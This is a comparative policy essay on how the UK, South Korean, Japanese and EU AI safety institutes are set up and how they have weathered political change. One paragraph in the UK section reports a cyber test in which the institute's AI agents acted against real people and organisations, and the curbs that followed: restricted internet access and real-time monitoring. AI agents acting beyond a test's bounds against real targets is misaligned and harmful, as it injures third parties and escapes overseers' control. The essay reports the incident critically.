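Britain, South Korea, Japan and the European Union set up bodies comparable to CAISI within about thirteen months of one another, starting in November 2023, each on a different legal footing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, but it has survived a change of ruling party, a change of prime minister and the abolition of its host ministry, and it has kept publishing.

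| | Legal basis | Host | Head | Political change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, no statute | Science ministry until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | A civil servant | New ruling party in 2024, new prime minister in 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, then the AI Basic Act | A state research institute | A former university professor | Impeachment, then a new ruling party in 2025 |
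| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, no statute of its own | A public agency under the economy ministry | A data specialist from the insurance industry | Three prime ministers from one party |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | The European Commission | A career official | New Commission in 2024 under the same president |

### Britain: a unit of the civil service

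Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and built the UK's AI Safety Institute from it that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute was a research team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could create or close it without an act of Parliament. The Conservative minister Michelle Donelan wrote the foreword to its founding paper, the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

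The director of the UK's AI Security Institute is a civil servant. British civil servants keep their posts when the government changes, and a 2010 law generally requires departments to hire them on merit after open competition, so an incoming minister can't simply put an ally in charge. The post has still changed hands. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* lists Ilott as director, but by February 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*.

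The institute's money comes through the ordinary budget. Sunak's government promised to maintain the taskforce's level of funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money, but this did not bind the next government. Labour took office in July 2024 and continued the funding. In November 2026 the government announced another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not include a separate figure for the institute, whose share could be small.

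The UK's AI institute faced its hardest test in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and abolished the science ministry within days. Two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had written to Burnham before the change to warn that breaking up the ministry's work, including the institute, "would slow momentum," Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that experts were divided over the result. The Institute for Government, a think tank, saw little reason to dismantle the ministry and noted that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and unsettle civil servants.

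The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government for the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on July 22. In September, ministers admitted that other parts of the old ministry still had not been assigned to a new department, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

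The British institute had moved closer to the head of government, as the White House planned for three CAISI officials that October. But Britain moved the whole institute and announced the move on a public web page. A named minister also answers to Parliament for the institute's work, so anyone who suspects interference at least knows whom to ask.

That minister, Kanishka Narayan, soon had to account for a cyber test in which the institute's AI agents had acted against real people and organizations. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, the institute stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published its findings. It was also restricting its test systems' internet access and monitoring tests in real time. The incident would have given a strong excuse to a government that wanted to close the institute, but Narayan told Parliament that its work would continue.

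The institute's largest known loss of 2026 was unrelated to politics. Jade Leung had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave the institute direct access to the prime minister. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government planned to name a new adviser "in due course." Legal protections can't stop people from choosing to leave, and a small institute is badly exposed when one person holds two such jobs.

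### The statute Britain keeps promising

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Late that year, press reports described a bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the UK's AI institute into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. An arm's-length body is a public organization that has some independence from ministers, although they usually fund it and choose its leaders.

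The UK government made the clearest official promise in January 2025. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), its response to an outside adviser's recommendations, it wrote that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body." It set a delivery date of spring 2025 but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

The campaign group ControlAI used the promise to argue that the institute should go further and become an independent regulator, with the power to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. That would change its relationship with the companies that now let it test their models voluntarily. OpenAI or Anthropic might share less with an inspector that could punish them, unless the law also required them to share. The institute has had few enemies, and it would make more as a regulator.

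Two parliamentary committees pressed the government in the autumn of 2026. One was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, found the law on AI "patchy and confused," with no single body to coordinate regulation. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted dedicated legislation and a new oversight body "with teeth." Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems. Parliament could pass a law to meet those concerns without changing the institute.

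In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee credited the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of compulsory incident reports.

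In a written answer on September 28, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The government repeated this position in its formal reply to the human rights committee on November 20. Ten days later, Burnham told senior members of Parliament that common international principles should come before national legislation, and the government has set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham hopes to agree those principles at the November 2027 summit of the G20 group of large economies. If a bill waits for that summit, the institute will have operated for at least four years without a statute.

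A statute would probably protect the institute less than American supporters of H.R. 9363 might assume. Lewis's condition for effective insulation, that laws must be hard to pass, does not hold in Britain, where the government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons and can repeal a law that gets in its way. In March 2025 Starmer announced the abolition of NHS England, the body that ran the health service in England under a 2012 act. Ministers began merging it into the health department before Parliament had repealed the act.

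A British statute would be useful mainly for giving the institute new powers or duties, such as a right to test models before release or a duty to publish results. The British government, like the American administration, can currently withhold an evaluation without breaking any law.

### What kept the institute going

Neither main party has treated the institute as the other's project. On November 30 Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset," according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

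Ministers also had a practical reason to keep it. As the business committee noted, American and Chinese companies develop most of the best models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain has little direct power over OpenAI or Moonshot, so a team that those companies respect is one of its few ways to learn what their models can do and influence how they release them. Any prime minister would want to do both, whatever their views on regulation.

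The institute also wrote to Prime Minister Burnham the day before he appeared in Parliament, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He read parts of the letter aloud and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. CAISI, by contrast, had no part in the White House's first response to Mythos. Ministers have less reason to neglect a body whose findings they quote, although a prime minister less interested in AI might not read such a letter.

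These supports depend on goodwill, some of it from abroad, which British legislation cannot guarantee. American companies can stop sharing unreleased models at any time. The US government could also cut off access by accident, as it did to parts of its own NSA when it restricted the export of Mythos 5.

### South Korea and Japan: hosts outside the ministries

South Korea's law names its AI Safety Institute but does not require the government to keep it. The science ministry opened the institute on November 27, 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI is a state-funded research organization with its own president, and its employees are not civil servants. The setup resembles an American national laboratory, except that no outside contractor runs it.

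Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14 and passed the AI Basic Act on December 26. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, became president in June. The institute kept its first director, Kim Myung-joo, a former professor at Seoul Women's University.

Lee's party held a majority in the assembly that passed the act, so the new president had no reason to see the institute as Yoon's project. The assembly voted during a constitutional crisis, which suggests unusually broad agreement on AI. That agreement probably protected the institute more than the wording of the law did.

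Under Article 12 of the Korean act, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, so the minister could stop operating it without breaking the law. The article lists the institute's work on risks, evaluation methods and standards, and allows the government to fund it. If Lee's government applied the test in the American order of March 2025, which keeps only the minimum a statute requires, it could eliminate the institute entirely. H.R. 9363 is stronger on this point because it requires the commerce secretary to establish a center. The Korean act does give the ministry a continuing need for expertise, since developers of the largest models must assess their risks and send the ministry the results.

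A state research institute also depends on the government's research budget. In 2024 Yoon's government cut national research spending by about 15 percent, which hit institutes like ETRI, and Lee's government then proposed a record increase for 2026. Housing the testers in such an institute frees them from civil service pay rules and direct orders by a minister, but doesn't protect them from these budget swings.

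Japan launched its AI institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry. The institute has no founding law of its own, though the agency does. Several ministries steer it through a liaison committee, so it would be awkward for one minister to end it alone. The institute's first head was Akiko Murakami, a data specialist from the insurer Sompo Japan.

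Hosting the institute in a public agency helps delay political changes, because the economy minister sets the IPA's objectives for several years at a time. The current period runs to March 2028, and the minister can revise the objectives earlier only through a formal process. The head of the agency, whom the minister appoints, could still cut the institute's staff while keeping to those objectives.

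Japan's AI promotion law, passed in May 2025, set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but did not give the country's AI institute a statutory basis. The institute has operated under three prime ministers, Fumio Kishida, Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, so the institute has not yet been through a change of governing party. Japan's experience is mainly evidence that a change of leader within one party need not be disruptive.

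### The European Union: duties in law, no separate body

The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest legal position of the four bodies, but it is the least separate from the executive. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by its own decision in January 2024 and placed it inside its digital policy department. The office has no legal personality or board, and the Commission can rearrange its entire budget. Lucilla Sioli, a career official, became its head.

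The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model through the developer's systems, and ask for its source code. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026, a year after the developers' duties.

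The EU's AI Office is the only institute in this comparison that can compel a company to hand over a model. But the AI Act allows evaluations without requiring them, and mainly when documents are insufficient or a serious risk needs investigating. Commissioners who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington or an American company could lawfully test very little. As a partial check, the act sets up a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder for officials to claim ignorance.

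A new team of commissioners took office in December 2024, still under Ursula von der Leyen, and put more weight on competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it could do on its own authority because the directive had not become law. In November it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, but it needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree because the Act was already law. The same proposal would have given the AI Office more work, including direct supervision of some AI products.

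The European approach protects duties and leaves the organization flexible. The Commission could rename the AI Office or merge it with another unit, but it would still have to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Similarly, if Congress gave the commerce secretary a duty to evaluate frontier models, that duty would survive a renaming of CAISI. After the FTC ruling, however, giving CAISI enforcement powers like the AI Office's would strengthen the president's claim to control it. The AI Office faces a milder form of that tension, since its independence from industry comes from powers that elected politicians ultimately direct.

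### What so few cases can show

Three AI testing bodies have been through a change of ruling party, and all three survived: Britain's in July 2024, the American one in January 2025 and South Korea's in June 2025. None had a founding statute in force when power changed hands; South Korea's act took effect only in January 2026. These cases show that a testing body can survive a change of party without a law, but not how much a law would help.

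Three surviving bodies are also too few to show whether the risk of closure is small or large. If each change of party carried a one-in-five risk of closure, all three would still survive about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if the risk were one in two, all three would survive one time in eight.

The comparison is also biased because governments chose legal forms for reasons that also affect whether an institute survives. Broad agreement on AI in South Korea produced the statute and probably also protected the institute. Strong supporters confound Lewis's estimates for American agencies in the same way. All of the bodies have also operated while AI models were becoming much more capable and more alarming, which gave governments good reasons to keep their testers under any legal form. There is no evidence yet from a time when ministers had lost interest in AI, which would be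 more informative.

The cases are more useful for studying how institutes can be weakened without being closed. Neither Britain nor the United States has established its AI institute by statute, so the lack of a statute cannot explain why only the American administration is known to have told its institute to stop publishing. The dispute in Washington over who controls model testing is a more likely cause.

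More evidence of how these institutes fare after a change of government will arrive too late to guide Congress on CAISI. The next American president takes office in January 2029, while Britain has until August 2029 to hold its next general election, a new European Commission is due later that year, and South Korea will choose its next president in 2030.
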